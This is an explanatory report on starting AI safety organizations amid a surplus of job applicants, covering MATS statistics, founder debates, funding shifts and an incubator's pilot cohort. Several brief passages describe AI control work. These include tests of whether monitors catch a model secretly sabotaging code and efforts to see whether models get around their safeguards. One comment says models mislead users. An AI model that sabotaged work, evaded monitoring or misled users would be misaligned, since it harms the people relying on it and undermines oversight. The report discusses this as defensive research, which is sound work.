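# Founding New AI Safety Organizations When Jobs in the Field Are Scarce

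## Why people without an AI safety job start organizations

AI safety is the effort to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of very capable systems or using them to build weapons. An AI safety organization is a nonprofit, company or research group whose stated main purpose is to reduce those risks. These organizations hire far fewer people than want to work at them, and some of the people they don't hire start their own.

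There are a few main kinds of AI safety organizations. Research groups look for ways to make AI systems safer. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. Evaluation companies test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Gray Swan does this with tools that assess a model's risks automatically. Training nonprofits prepare newcomers for the field. One of the most prestigious is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. Advocacy groups try to influence governments and the public. PauseAI, for example, campaigns for governments to pause AI development.

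Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, also employ many safety researchers, but their main business is building AI. People in the field disagree about whether to count them as AI safety organizations. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives founders too little status and support. One reader replied that the central examples of AI safety founders were surely the people who started Anthropic and OpenAI. In response, Kidd listed independent organizations, including Redwood, and estimated that about 150 organizations promote AI safety.

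### More applicants than openings

"Applicant surplus" means that qualified applicants for AI safety jobs and training places far outnumber the openings. MATS, which publishes unusually detailed figures on its applicants, accepted 33% of them in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By summer 2025, according to Kidd, it accepted 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first stage of the application, and about 7% of those who finished every stage. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, published by MATS, gives a comparable rate for summer 2026 of 5.7%, or 126 offers for 2,203 applications.

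The program grew from 31 fellows in MATS's *Summer 2022* to 98 in *Summer 2025* and 120 in *Summer 2026*. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, including duplicates. Applications therefore rose by about half in a year, while places rose by about a fifth. Application numbers dip in the winter rounds.

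Kidd described the gap as a difference in growth rates. Applications from would-be fellows were growing by a factor of more than 1.5 a year, while the number of researchers working on safety grew by a factor of only 1.25. At those rates, applications would more than triple in three years, while the number of researchers would not quite double.

The last stage of the 2026 MATS round gives a better idea than raw counts of how good the rejected applicants were. At least one mentor ranked each of 189 people. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63, a third of the total, on a waiting list.

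Selection before that point was imprecise. MATS (2026) reviewed its own selection process and found that fellows' applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in the ratings their mentors later gave them, depending on the cohort. Because only admitted fellows receive ratings, these figures understate how informative applications are across the whole pool. Even so, a fair number of capable people are probably rejected.

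Other programs are at least as hard to get into. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one during 2026. Few advertised jobs suit these graduates. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) lists 69 open roles at eight safety organizations on June 17, 2026, and only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers. Eight organizations is a small sample, and employers fill some jobs without advertising them.

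In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), one organization reported 670 applications for a single special projects role, and one hiring manager said that each round usually brought at least 20 people who looked qualified to advance straight away. Yet interviewees also described posts that stayed empty for months. Zurek's explanation is that most of the surplus applicants are junior, while employers are short of senior researchers who can work without supervision and train others. A new organization staffed from this surplus faces the same shortage, because it has to supply its own supervision.

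### How many trainees become founders

The most quoted figure comes from MATS, which said in August 2026 that 10% of its 631 alumni had co-founded active AI safety startups. It also credited alumni with more than 30 new initiatives. An earlier MATS announcement gave the same 10% for people who had finished before 2025. Its examples included Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and Timaeus, which studies how training data shapes a model.

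The evidence behind the figure is thin. MATS did not explain in its August announcement how it counted founders, and the alumni surveys it has described at length do not include a founder share. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four programs, 46% of the total, answered MATS's questions about their careers. In written answers, one said they were co-founding a for-profit safety company, and several, asked about other outcomes, mentioned starting research organizations. A 2025 survey about publications, funding and employers drew 123 replies, and MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply. The results were more sobering for one small group, the fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. MATS found one who had co-founded an organization, while a third were doing independent research and 17% had no job that December. The percentages fit a group of about 18 people,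 which would make the founder share roughly 6%.

These figures cover only people whom MATS admitted. Most of the surplus is people whom MATS and similar programs rejected, and nobody knows how many of them start organizations. Zurek could not find a count of new AI safety organizations and guessed that the yearly number is in the low tens.

### Pushed and pulled founders

Some people start an organization because they can't find a job (pushed founders), while others do it to pursue an idea they would give up a good job for (pulled founders).

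*Stop Applying And Get To Work* shows how a lack of jobs can push people toward starting something themselves. Its writer began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025, spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, and then advised others in the same position to change strategy entirely if they could motivate themselves and had savings to fall back on. Other founders are not short of job options. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, with a grant that Coefficient Giving announced in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

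Most founders' motives are harder to classify, because people tend to finish training programs with an idea for a project and no job. They can easily have found a partner too. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator in the program. If a fellow and a collaborator then start an organization around their project, both the idea and the lack of a job played a part, and the founders may not know which mattered more.

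Pay and status also make it harder to tell whether founders were motivated by an idea or by a lack of jobs. Kidd observed that research roles in AI safety usually bring more of both than founding does. Someone with a good idea may therefore look for a research job first and return to the idea only after failing to get one. That person seems to have become a founder for lack of a job, even though the idea came first. Because funders pay for ideas, founders also have reason to describe a gap in the field in their grant proposals and leave out their job rejections.

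The useful test is whether the person would still start the organization if they got a good job offer tomorrow. Founders can ask themselves this, but the published alumni surveys don't measure it. Zurek points out that incubators and funders look for credibility, which people mostly gain through the same research route from which the pushed founders were rejected. Pushed founders therefore probably make up a larger share of those who try than of those who get funding and recognition.

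### Four undergraduates and an events service

People can start early and tentatively. In *We want to run AI safety events for you!*, posted in November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, four undergraduates (andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues, 2026) offered to organize retreats, workshops and hackathons for safety organizations short of operations staff. The partner organization would pay for the event and supply its content, and the students would plan it for free while they built a track record. They had already run a 50-person weekend retreat and founded AI safety groups at two universities. They wrote that, depending on growth, they might found a long-term organization or turn to something else.

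Their offer fits both descriptions. They name a gap that Zurek also sees, listing operations posts among the hardest in the field to fill, and they mention no failed applications. But people also work unpaid to earn a reputation when a field is hard to enter in the usual ways.

Before paying for such a group, a funder would probably first ask for its theory of change, a short written account of how an organization expects its work to lead to the result it wants. For the events service, the account might be that students plan a workshop, which saves researchers at the host organization weeks of work. The workshop then happens sooner, or happens when it otherwise wouldn't have, and people who meet there start useful safety research. Any step can fail, and writing the steps down helps a reader see which one to doubt, in this case the last. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked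 Questions* for founders, a reason to ask for this account is that a nonprofit has no rising revenue to show that its work is succeeding, and even a company's revenue may not track the impact it cares about.

Counterfactual impact is the difference a person or project makes compared with what would have happened without them. If students help with a workshop that the host would have run anyway, their counterfactual impact is the staff time they saved. Similarly, if the next-best candidate for a job is also strong, the person hired adds only the difference between the two of them. A founder who creates work that nobody else would have done may add more, but also uses grant money and colleagues that other projects could have had. After years of applications, one alumnus who replied to MATS in 2024 was "starting to doubt that my counterfactual impact would be good".

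Runway is the number of months an organization can keep operating on the money it has. Coefficient Giving intends its exploratory grants to provide 9 to 18 months of runway, and its larger grants for launching an organization to provide 18 to 36. Undergraduates who work for free spend almost nothing and can carry on as long as their studies and patience allow. A person who has left a job lives on savings until a grant arrives, which is presumably why *Stop Applying And Get To Work* limits its advice to people with a financial safety net.

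### From the 2023 call to the 2026 call

AI safety already had more job seekers than jobs in summer 2022, when money for it was plentiful. Many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area that summer hoping to work in the field, and very few got jobs, Kidd recalled in an interview with Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that autumn, and the field lost a large source of grants.

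Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that existing organizations could not grow fast enough to use the talent applying to them. Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places. The low end counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high end those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. Hobbhahn based the estimate on impressions from hiring rounds and training programs and said it had no solid methodology.

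Incubators, programs that help people form and launch organizations, came next. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25 with eleven young organizations, and Seldon Lab and others have since opened programs. MATS, which had trained researchers from the start, added a track for founders in its Autumn 2026 program.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It also wants more people to start organizations, but its concern is a shortage of people for projects, whereas Hobbhahn's was a shortage of places for people. In December 2025, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it said that it received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted done, and described how it headhunts founders to fill the gaps. In September 2026 it opened a general call for founders, *Project Tailwind*. It is especially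 interested in staff at frontier labs, who already have jobs. A rejected fellowship applicant does not closely match the founder it has in mind, although the backgrounds it welcomes include experience of founding or scaling events.

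## Deciding whether a new organization is warranted

A person who finishes a training program without finding a job in AI safety can keep applying, ask for a grant to do independent research, propose a new team inside an existing organization, or found an organization. Many people combine these, for instance by applying for jobs while trying out an idea with a friend.

Applying for existing jobs places little burden on other people, and anyone who is hired gets colleagues and a supervisor. But applying can take most of a year, and the person hired adds little if the runner-up is nearly as good.

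Independent research takes only one person, a plan and a grant, but Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* calls it a temporary solution for a small group, because people with families or established careers rarely accept the risk and many people work better in a team. One reader who replied, an experienced machine learning engineer and former team leader, had spent about a year and a half on independent safety research, partly on a small grant, while many organizations turned down their applications. They had thought of taking an ordinary part-time job just to have colleagues again. They later got a good position with an employer they met through the post.

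A team inside an existing organization gets payroll, an office and a known name from the start. Coefficient Giving wants to hear proposals for such teams as well as for new organizations, and suggests this route where the host has expertise, relationships or scarce resources that a newcomer would struggle to match. A rejected job applicant may have to pitch the team to an organization that turned them down. The proposal probably has a better chance if it comes with its own funding or a partner the host already trusts.

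Founders choose their own direction and can create jobs for others. They also have to raise money, hire, supervise and decide what is worth doing, all at once and usually for the first time.

### The argument for founding

Hobbhahn's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people could do useful safety work within months of being hired, but nobody hires them.
2. Existing organizations cannot grow fast enough to take them in before very capable AI arrives.
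3. Independent research suits only a few of them.
4. A new organization that fails costs little, because its members would otherwise have contributed little, and they leave with new skills.
5. Therefore people should start more organizations, and funders should pay for the attempts, even if more than half fail.

In 2023 Hobbhahn roughly estimated that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on aligning AI. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo moon program about 400,000, so a problem of similar difficulty would need roughly a thousand times as many people as alignment had. Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth every four years. If transformative AI arrived by about 2033, the field would need to grow tenfold every two years, which Hobbhahn thought would probably require new organizations.

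Nobody knows whether AI safety resembles either project, so the thousandfold target is weak evidence. The growth rates are more informative. Kidd reported in 2025 that the number of safety researchers was growing by 25% a year, and at that rate it takes about ten years to grow tenfold. Old and new organizations together have therefore grown much more slowly than Hobbhahn thought the old ones could grow alone.

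Organizations with hundreds of good applicants may still find it hard to hire more of them. Magdalena Wache, who replied to Hobbhahn's post, once favored expanding existing organizations because they already have managers and office systems, but concluded after talking to people who worked at a few of them that growth is harder than it looks. Large groups are harder to manage and coordinate, change direction slowly, and save less on overhead than one would expect. Their projects also share a reputation, so one team's mistake can damage the others. Wache added that ordinary companies face similar pressures, which is partly why they push employees to work longer hours instead of hiring more people part-time.

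Another reader doubted that small organizations grow faster. Companies of different sizes tend to grow by similar percentages, so a large one usually adds more people in a year than a small one. An organization of 200 that grows by 10% adds 20 people, which is more than most new organizations employ. Hobbhahn had said earlier that the choice between joining and founding depends partly on how large the field needs to be. If a handful of organizations with 100 to 500 members in total are enough, joining one is probably better. If the field needs far more people, starting new ones seems better.

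The premise that founders lose little by failing is the weakest, because it isn't true of all of them. It holds for a person who would otherwise have kept sending applications or taken a job unrelated to safety, but not for someone a good organization would have hired within a few months. Hobbhahn answered that the large labs can offer more money, status and computing power, so they could probably recruit anyone they wanted from a small organization. This suggests that people won't get stuck, but it doesn't make up for the months they spend there. The premise also ignores the time that grantmakers and advisers could have spent on other projects.

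Some readers thought failure could do active harm. One of them, Cleo, argued that investors can back risky startups because they can't lose more than they put in, whereas an AI safety organization can do as much harm as good. Kidd thought serious harm was hard to cause by accident, given how much effort already goes into making AI more capable. Kidd's exceptions were a new company building frontier models and an advocacy group that turned people against the cause. Hobbhahn had made a similar point in 2023, when an organization with less than about $50 million could not train models near the frontier.

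### Multiplier effects

Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that a founder can recruit, train and employ many people, while a researcher who takes a job adds only their own work. Kidd wanted the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years. That would take growth of about 33% to 78% a year, whereas 25% a year would make the field about six times larger. Applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing by 120% a year, so Kidd did not think a lack of interested people was holding the field back.

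Kidd also thought that the field repels the people it needs as founders. Worry about AI catastrophe attracts skeptical, cautious people who like theory, and those habits don't win over investors or get a first product out quickly. A reader added that a founder's counterfactual impact can include every job in the organization, if nobody else would have started it.

Organizations that bring more people into the field also magnify mistakes. One commenter helped recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, between 2018 and 2020. The participant this commenter most clearly influenced had been uninterested in AI safety, decided during the workshop to work on it, and within months left a job outside machine learning to work on making OpenAI's models more capable. Another commenter argued that new founders and the people they recruit tend to drift from the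 important problem toward an easier one. Kidd replied with a rough estimate that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on AI capabilities at frontier labs.

The recruiter's story is a single case, and Kidd's estimate covers one well-run program. Still, they suggest asking a founder who promises a multiplier effect what work the extra people will do, because a founder who can't answer is only counting recruits.

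### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 money and grantmakers were scarce. Ajeya Cotra, then in charge of technical AI safety grants at what is now Coefficient Giving, told Hobbhahn in a reply that no one else there worked mainly on such grants. Cotra had put off open calls because there wasn't enough time to read the proposals. The funder also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to retrain, because grants to new organizations, especially those with young founders, had often led to complications. Its open call of September 2026 is therefore a large change in policy.

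More money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies going public. Anthropic did so in November. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and nonprofits are preparing to expand. Nobody knows yet how much of this money will reach AI safety.

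All this money depends on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who follow AI safety funding how likely frontier labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that some of the field's main donors also hold much of their wealth in AI. A founder who wins a first grant in a boom could therefore need a second one after a crash, when other organizations need money too.

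Hobbhahn's 2023 argument was partly aimed at funders, who have largely accepted it. Money is less often the obstacle now, so the case for a particular organization depends more on whether its founders have a good idea and the judgment to pursue it.

### Founder or manager

In the post, Hobbhahn advises most people to join an organization, find a mentor and help it grow rather than found one, and advises people who already have a safety job to stay there in nearly all cases. The main exception he gives is someone whose research plan could occupy many other people but whose employer can't provide the means to develop it.

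One reader thought even this exception might be too generous, because most people able to found an organization could also become middle or senior managers in an existing one and would probably achieve more there. Hobbhahn replied that this depends on how much managing they would get to do, since organizations were hiring too slowly for a newcomer to build a team as quickly as a founder could. Management skill is also hard to use inside an organization whose plans differ from one's own.

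Neither side had data. The manager's route is also a poor comparison for most rejected applicants, because nobody has offered them even a research job. The comparison matters more for the experienced people Coefficient Giving hopes to attract, because they have a good alternative to founding an organization. For them, the natural compromise is to lead a new team under an existing employer. Some people cannot join an existing AI safety organization because their country has none and they can't or don't want to move.

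### How much experience a founder needs

Neel Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind and had mentored about 50 people in four years, according to the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. In reply to Kidd, Nanda recommended founding an organization only after getting some experience in the field. A junior employee can defer to a mentor, but a founder constantly has to judge what is worth doing, often with no clear sign when the judgment is wrong. Nanda struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. The advice also applies to groups that follow an existing research plan. Nanda thought most attempts to found organizations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior, were doomed.

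Someone then asked whether Apollo Research had anyone that experienced when it started. A commenter pointed to Chris Akin, its chief operating officer, who joined shortly after it was founded. Another commenter objected that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety, and that Akin's LinkedIn profile showed none. Hobbhahn's forum profile, under the name mariushobbhahn, lists a PhD course in machine learning, part-time work at the research group Epoch, and independent safety research before Apollo. This is more experience than most rejected applicants have, but it doesn't include a long period of leading safety researchers.

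Apollo is therefore evidence against a strict version of Nanda's rule, but it fits a looser version that requires only a few years of relevant research. A single success doesn't settle the matter, and neither does Nanda's memory of organizations that went well. A proper test would compare how experienced and inexperienced founders fared, including those whose organizations closed, and nobody in the discussion had that data.

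Kidd replied that people learn to found by founding, as they learn research by doing it. MATS had taken a similar chance on Nanda, who had written relatively few papers and done little mentoring when it first invited him to be a mentor. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research startups. The disagreement was about other work, such as training, advocacy and products, where Kidd thought the bar might be surprisingly low. Even there, most of Kidd's examples of good founders had already run smaller projects of the same kind, such as university groups.

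In 2023, Hobbhahn answered a related objection, that the field lacked good research plans and people able to lead them. Hobbhahn wrote that most people who gain experience leading research go to the big labs and stay there, so waiting for them would take a long time. Hobbhahn knew many people without leadership experience who seemed able to run a project of 3 to 10 people. They could begin by repeating and extending other groups' work for a year or so and develop their own ideas along the way.

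Nanda compares founding with a job under a good mentor, while Hobbhahn compares it with independent research or no contribution at all, so both can be right about different people. A rejected applicant with a realistic chance of a supervised job within a few months should probably follow Nanda's advice. Someone without that chance has more reason to follow Hobbhahn's, though Nanda suggests that such people find an experienced co-founder.

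### Feedback and the "5th evals company"

One reader of Kidd's post argued that AI safety nonprofits take their cues from funders, frontier labs and the opinions of people in the San Francisco Bay Area because they have no market to correct them. The reader wrote that the largest funder's views are close to Anthropic's, and that a founder who mainly wants to build something big will therefore tend to drift toward work that the labs and that funder already like. The reader had more confidence in researchers who reluctantly start a team because they see work they can't do alone.

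Because of the same worry, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, argued that founders in this position need their own understanding of the problem. He thought they should either write and publish enough to show that they have it or work for a substantial time under someone who does. Kidd agreed that founders should put their ideas up for criticism, but did not think this had to mean original research or forum posts. To counter narrow thinking, Kidd relied on variety at MATS, which deliberately includes mentors with unusual views and makes the people who choose them declare conflicts of interest.

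Kidd suggested that founders join incubators, circulate pitches and answer funders' calls. L Rudolf L, a writer on LessWrong, replied that founders who do this learn what everyone already believes, and so start the "5th evals company" (evals are tests of AI models) or the fourth interpretability lab. A new organization is worth having when there is an important problem that nobody is working on, and founders can't find such a problem by asking around, because most people haven't noticed it. L Rudolf L gave METR, which tests how well AI models carry out long tasks by themselves, as an example of a group that succeeded partly because it started before the idea was popular.

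Kidd saw nothing wrong with a fifth evaluation company. Only three or four of a decent size existed, and they had to examine many models that kept changing. A newcomer could specialize, for instance in biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that manipulate people. Kidd added that technology founders rarely give up because a competitor exists if demand is high.

The two views agree on that proviso. A company shows demand by selling things, but a nonprofit can keep receiving grants for tests that nobody uses. So the number of existing evaluation groups matters less than whether somebody is waiting for a new one's results. If three labs or a government institute have asked a new group for a particular test, the group fills a gap, even in a crowded area. A group that offers a slightly different version of what METR does, with no particular user in mind, probably doesn't.

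### Short forecasts

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports its authors' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Hobbhahn's call for faster growth assumed a date of about 2033.

Shorter AI timelines make the work more urgent but leave a new organization less time to become useful. Coefficient Giving envisions an exploration period of nine to 18 months, so founders who begin in January 2027 would start hiring in earnest between October 2027 and July 2028. They can apply for the larger grant as soon as an idea goes well, possibly within three months.

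The forecast also weakens the premise about unused talent. Kidd expected AI to take over or supplement more of the work of researchers who mainly run experiments, as most MATS graduates do. Kidd thought people who manage and support others would be in greater demand, and that knowledge of the wider problem might become important again. A plan to hire ten junior researchers in 2028 is therefore weaker than the same plan was in 2023.

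Hobbhahn disagreed with people who think funders should save their money until the final stretch. He argued that funders need people who know how to spend it, and that skills and tools take time to build. This is a good reason to train a team early, but it doesn't justify a project that produces nothing for three years.

A sensible response is to prefer organizations that can deliver something within about six months. They will be useful in time if the forecast is right, and they can still grow if it is several years too early. Founders of an organization that needs five years to become useful are betting that the forecast is wrong, and they should say so when they ask for money. The alternatives should be judged the same way, since a year spent on applications uses up more of the important period if that period is short.

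### How to decide

Coefficient Giving advises anyone who is not ready to give considerable time to a new organization over the coming years to look for a role on an important team instead. It gives the same advice to anyone whose idea an existing organization could carry out better.

Everyone else can start by writing a one-page theory of change, which Kidd recommends circulating among friends, on forums and in a network for AI safety founders. Suppose that two researchers want to write tests that show whether a monitoring system notices when an AI model secretly sabotages computer code. Their page might say that they will write the tests, safety staff at a frontier lab will run them before a release and fix the weaknesses they find, and fewer acts of sabotage will then succeed. The doubtful step is the second one, because busy staff may ignore tests from two strangers. The researchers can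 check this with a few emails before they write any code.

The next step is to talk to people who already work on the problem, which Coefficient Giving strongly recommends before starting something new. These conversations may lead the founders to join an existing group, and if they don't, the founders will have gained contacts and perhaps supporters. Founders can ask whether the other group has tried the idea, why it stopped, and whether it would use the results. L Rudolf L's warning applies here too, since conversations can show whether somebody is already filling a gap but are a poor way to discover one. Founders should therefore arrive with an idea of their own.

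Founders should then ask whether frontier labs will do the work anyway. Labs have more staff, more computing power, better access to their own models, and a commercial reason to make their products more reliable. Habryka expected many young founders to end up selling labs training environments (simulated tasks on which models practice) with only a loose connection to safety. A commenter described a hypothetical environment that teaches a model to navigate Wikipedia. Its makers would present it as a way to reduce false statements, but it would mostly make the model more capable. Another reader defended some of this work, arguing that today's models often mislead users about routine tasks, which makes it hard to spot the lies that matter.

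Outsiders are in a stronger position when the work requires independence, such as judging a lab's safety claims in public or comparing rival companies' models. If a lab would do the same work a year later, the founders only get it done a year sooner. That may be worth a lot or nothing, depending on what happens during the year.

The last step, before starting work, is for the founders to write down a date by which they will stop if they haven't achieved a specific, observable result. Hobbhahn suggested that two to five people work together for half a year on independent funding, and disband without hard feelings if they don't get on or can't find a good research plan. For the sabotage tests, the founders could continue only if two outside teams have run them by the end of June and at least one wants to use them again. Founders need to set this condition early because later they will have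 salaries and reputations to protect, and they won't have falling sales as a sign that the work is failing.

### One applicant, two options

Suppose an applicant has finished a research fellowship, reached the final round at two organizations and received no offer. A friend from the fellowship wants to found an organization with the applicant to build the sabotage tests. The applicant can keep applying for two years or found the organization now.

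The table compares the two options by the useful work each would produce. All the figures are invented to show which ones matter.

| | Keep applying | Found the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the job or the funding | 50% | 30% |
| Useful months within the next 24 | 13 | 12 |
| Value of each month (supervised work = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 20% | 70% |
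| Expected result, in supervised months | 1.3 | 1.3 |

An applicant who keeps applying finds a job after eight months, if at all, and needs three more to learn it. After that, 20% of their work counts as additional, because a strong runner-up would have done the rest. Founders need a year to raise money and produce a first usable test. Each month of their work counts for half as much because they are unsupervised, but most of that work would not otherwise happen.

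With these figures the two options are about equal, so small changes decide between them. If an experienced researcher joins as co-founder and the value of a month rises from 0.5 to 0.9, founding produces 2.3 months, compared with 1.3 for the other option. If a frontier lab turns out to be building the same tests and the share of new work falls from 70% to 20%, founding produces only 0.4. Kidd's multiplier can also be large. Two employees who are as productive as the founder and would otherwise have done no safety work would triple the result to 3.8, though a first-time founder may struggle to supervise them. If AI takes over the research after 15 months, so that only those months count, both options fall to between 0.3 and 0.4.

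The table leaves out the grant, which could have paid for another project, and any harm that the tests might do. It does show which facts to find out first. Within a few weeks, the applicant can learn whether an experienced researcher would join and whether a lab is already building the tests, while still applying for jobs. If nobody experienced has joined by the end of June and nobody outside has run the tests, the two friends should stop, and each can show the code to the next employer.

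## Finding a co-founder and joining an incubator

The two friends in that example already had each other as co-founders. Many would-be founders have an idea but no co-founder, or time to start an organization but no idea. Incubators exist partly to bring these people together.

The easiest place to look for a co-founder is among people one has already worked with. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, runs a five-day program for possible co-founders. Its account of the program, *Incubator Week*, recommends thinking back over former colleagues, collaborators and friends, because the right person is probably one of them. People without such contacts can go to matching events. AI Safety Founders, a community for people starting organizations in the field, drew 50 people to one in San Francisco, where the hosts grouped guests by the problem they were working on. The program for *AI Safety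 Co-Founder Matching* included a series of two-minute conversations. Conversations that short can show whether a second meeting is worthwhile, but people need more time to find out whether they can run an organization together.

### Testing a partner

In BlueDot's program, a pair spends five days on a real problem in AI safety. They work out which threats matter most, call experts, build and test a response, and pitch for a grant if they still want to work together. Neither has to quit their job, and BlueDot points out that a week is much less to ask of a friend than founding an organization.

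A useful trial project resembles the later job, including its unpleasant parts. Two prospective co-founders could spend two weeks writing three sabotage tests and send them to an outside researcher. After getting the researcher's feedback, each could separately write down what the pair should do next. If one wants to publish the tests and the other wants to sell them, they have found a serious disagreement before taking any funding.

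Some questions won't come up in two weeks, so the partners have to ask them directly. How many months can each go without pay? Would either leave for a job at a frontier lab? Who decides when they disagree, and who keeps the code and the name if one of them leaves? A founder who started an organization because jobs were scarce may find the question about leaving for a lab awkward, but their partner needs the answer more than anyone else.

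Even a good short trial can't show how a potential co-founder behaves after a third rejected grant proposal. The half-year trial that Hobbhahn recommended is more likely to, but few people can afford it without funding. A reasonable compromise is to start with a week or two and treat the first grant as a longer trial, with a set date for both partners to say whether they want to continue.

### What a split costs

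Suppose two founders have a grant that pays them both for 12 months, which should fund 24 person-months of work. One leaves after four months. The other takes three months to find a replacement and spends half of that time looking. By the end of the year the organization has had 19.5 person-months of work, 4.5 fewer than planned, even if the replacement is fully productive from the first day. The salary saved during the search can fund some of the missing work later, but that work is still delayed.

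A two-week trial takes one person-month of the pair's time, though they lose less than that if they keep what they produce. With these invented figures, the trial saves more time than it takes if it prevents a split in more than about two cases out of nine.

The arithmetic omits some of the damage a co-founder's departure can do. A funder who backed two people may want to reconsider the grant when only one remains. In a company, the person who leaves may own half the shares. Founders usually guard against this with vesting, under which each earns their shares gradually over several years of work. A charity has no shares to divide, but its founders can still quarrel over the code, the name and the contacts.

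A founder who works alone avoids all this, but has nobody to share the work or point out bad decisions. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25. In its original proposal for the program, it rated the chance that a significant portion of its organizations would fail to have a big impact as medium to high, and the first reason it listed was a poor fit between co-founders.

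### Inside an incubator

Catalyze looked for three kinds of people when it opened applications in 2024. The first were researchers or engineers with a good understanding of AI safety. The second were generalists who could handle finance, contracts and hiring, or had founded something before, and who knew roughly as much about AI safety as a BlueDot introductory course teaches. The third had some of both kinds of skills. Applicants needed either a preliminary plan for a research organization or a willingness to work on someone else's.

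The first phase took place online in November and December. Participants worked on joint projects, which developed their proposals and showed them what their potential co-founders were like to work with. Toward the end, participants decided whether to commit to their partner, and Catalyze decided whether each pair was ready for the next phase.

The second phase began in London in January. The partners worked side by side to set up their organization and prepare to raise money, and kept testing whether they suited each other. They did not have to follow a fixed class schedule. Mentors and advisers held office hours, and founders could ask for a stipend. Catalyze also introduced them to its seed network of donors and investors who consider giving new organizations their first funding.

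Catalyze originally proposed something more like a course, starting with a month of online lectures and workshops on subjects such as writing a theory of change, managing research, raising money and hiring. Participants would do the assignments together, which would also test their partnerships. They would then spend two months in London, pitching to the seed network near the end. A panel of outside experts with differing opinions would help choose the research proposals, looking for a clear path to impact and room to grow.

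This version would have cost $635,000 for 20 participants, or about $32,000 each. Nearly half of the money would have gone to housing and stipends of $2,400 a month. By mid-2024 Catalyze had raised about $130,000 and was preparing an adjusted version.

Catalyze was reluctant to save money by admitting fewer people, because each participant would have fewer possible partners. For example, cutting a group of ten researchers and ten generalists to eight of each shrinks the group by a fifth but reduces the number of possible researcher-generalist pairs by more than a third, from 100 to 64.

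### The eleven organizations

More than 200 people applied to the pilot, according to Catalyze, and it produced eleven organizations with 16 named founders in total. At most about one applicant in twelve therefore became a founder through the program. The table summarizes the plans Catalyze published for these organizations.

| Organization | What it set out to do | Legal form | Sum sought |
|---|---|---|---|
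| Wiser Human | Test whether AI models can get around the safeguards meant to control them | Probably nonprofit | $400,000 |
| Unnamed project of Jacques Thibodeau | Build tools that automate safety research | Public benefit corporation | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | Build a box for AI hardware that detects tampering | Company | Up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a related project |
| Netholabs | Record the brain activity of mice in order to build faithful computer models of brains | Company | Not stated |
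| More Light | Protect people inside frontier labs who speak up | Nonprofit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Use AI agents to do safety research | Probably nonprofit | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Turn AI control research into tools that companies can use | Nonprofit | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | Develop research methods that adapt to their context with the help of AI | Nonprofit at first | $100,000–500,000 |
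| Anchor Research | Test how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks | Probably nonprofit | $50,000–200,000 |
| Aintelope | Simulate brain-like mechanisms that might make AI cooperative | Nonprofit | 475,000 (currency not stated) |
| AI Leadership Collective | Train frontier lab employees to introduce safety practices at work | Nonprofit | $264,000 for six months |

Eight of the eleven were nonprofits or leaning that way, and a typical request was for $400,000 to $500,000. That is small by the standards of late 2026, when Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $2 million just to explore an idea.

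Seven of the eleven organizations listed only one founder, which is surprising for a program meant to help people find co-founders. Catalyze had hoped that at least three in five participants would find a co-founder through the program and still be working with them four months after it ended. Its later results report didn't include this figure.

Two of the solo founders, Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta (who had started Lyra Research), were both trying to automate safety research and went on to found Coordinal Research together. This is a good outcome for an incubator, since two small groups with nearly the same plan became one, although Coordinal later had co-founder splits of its own.

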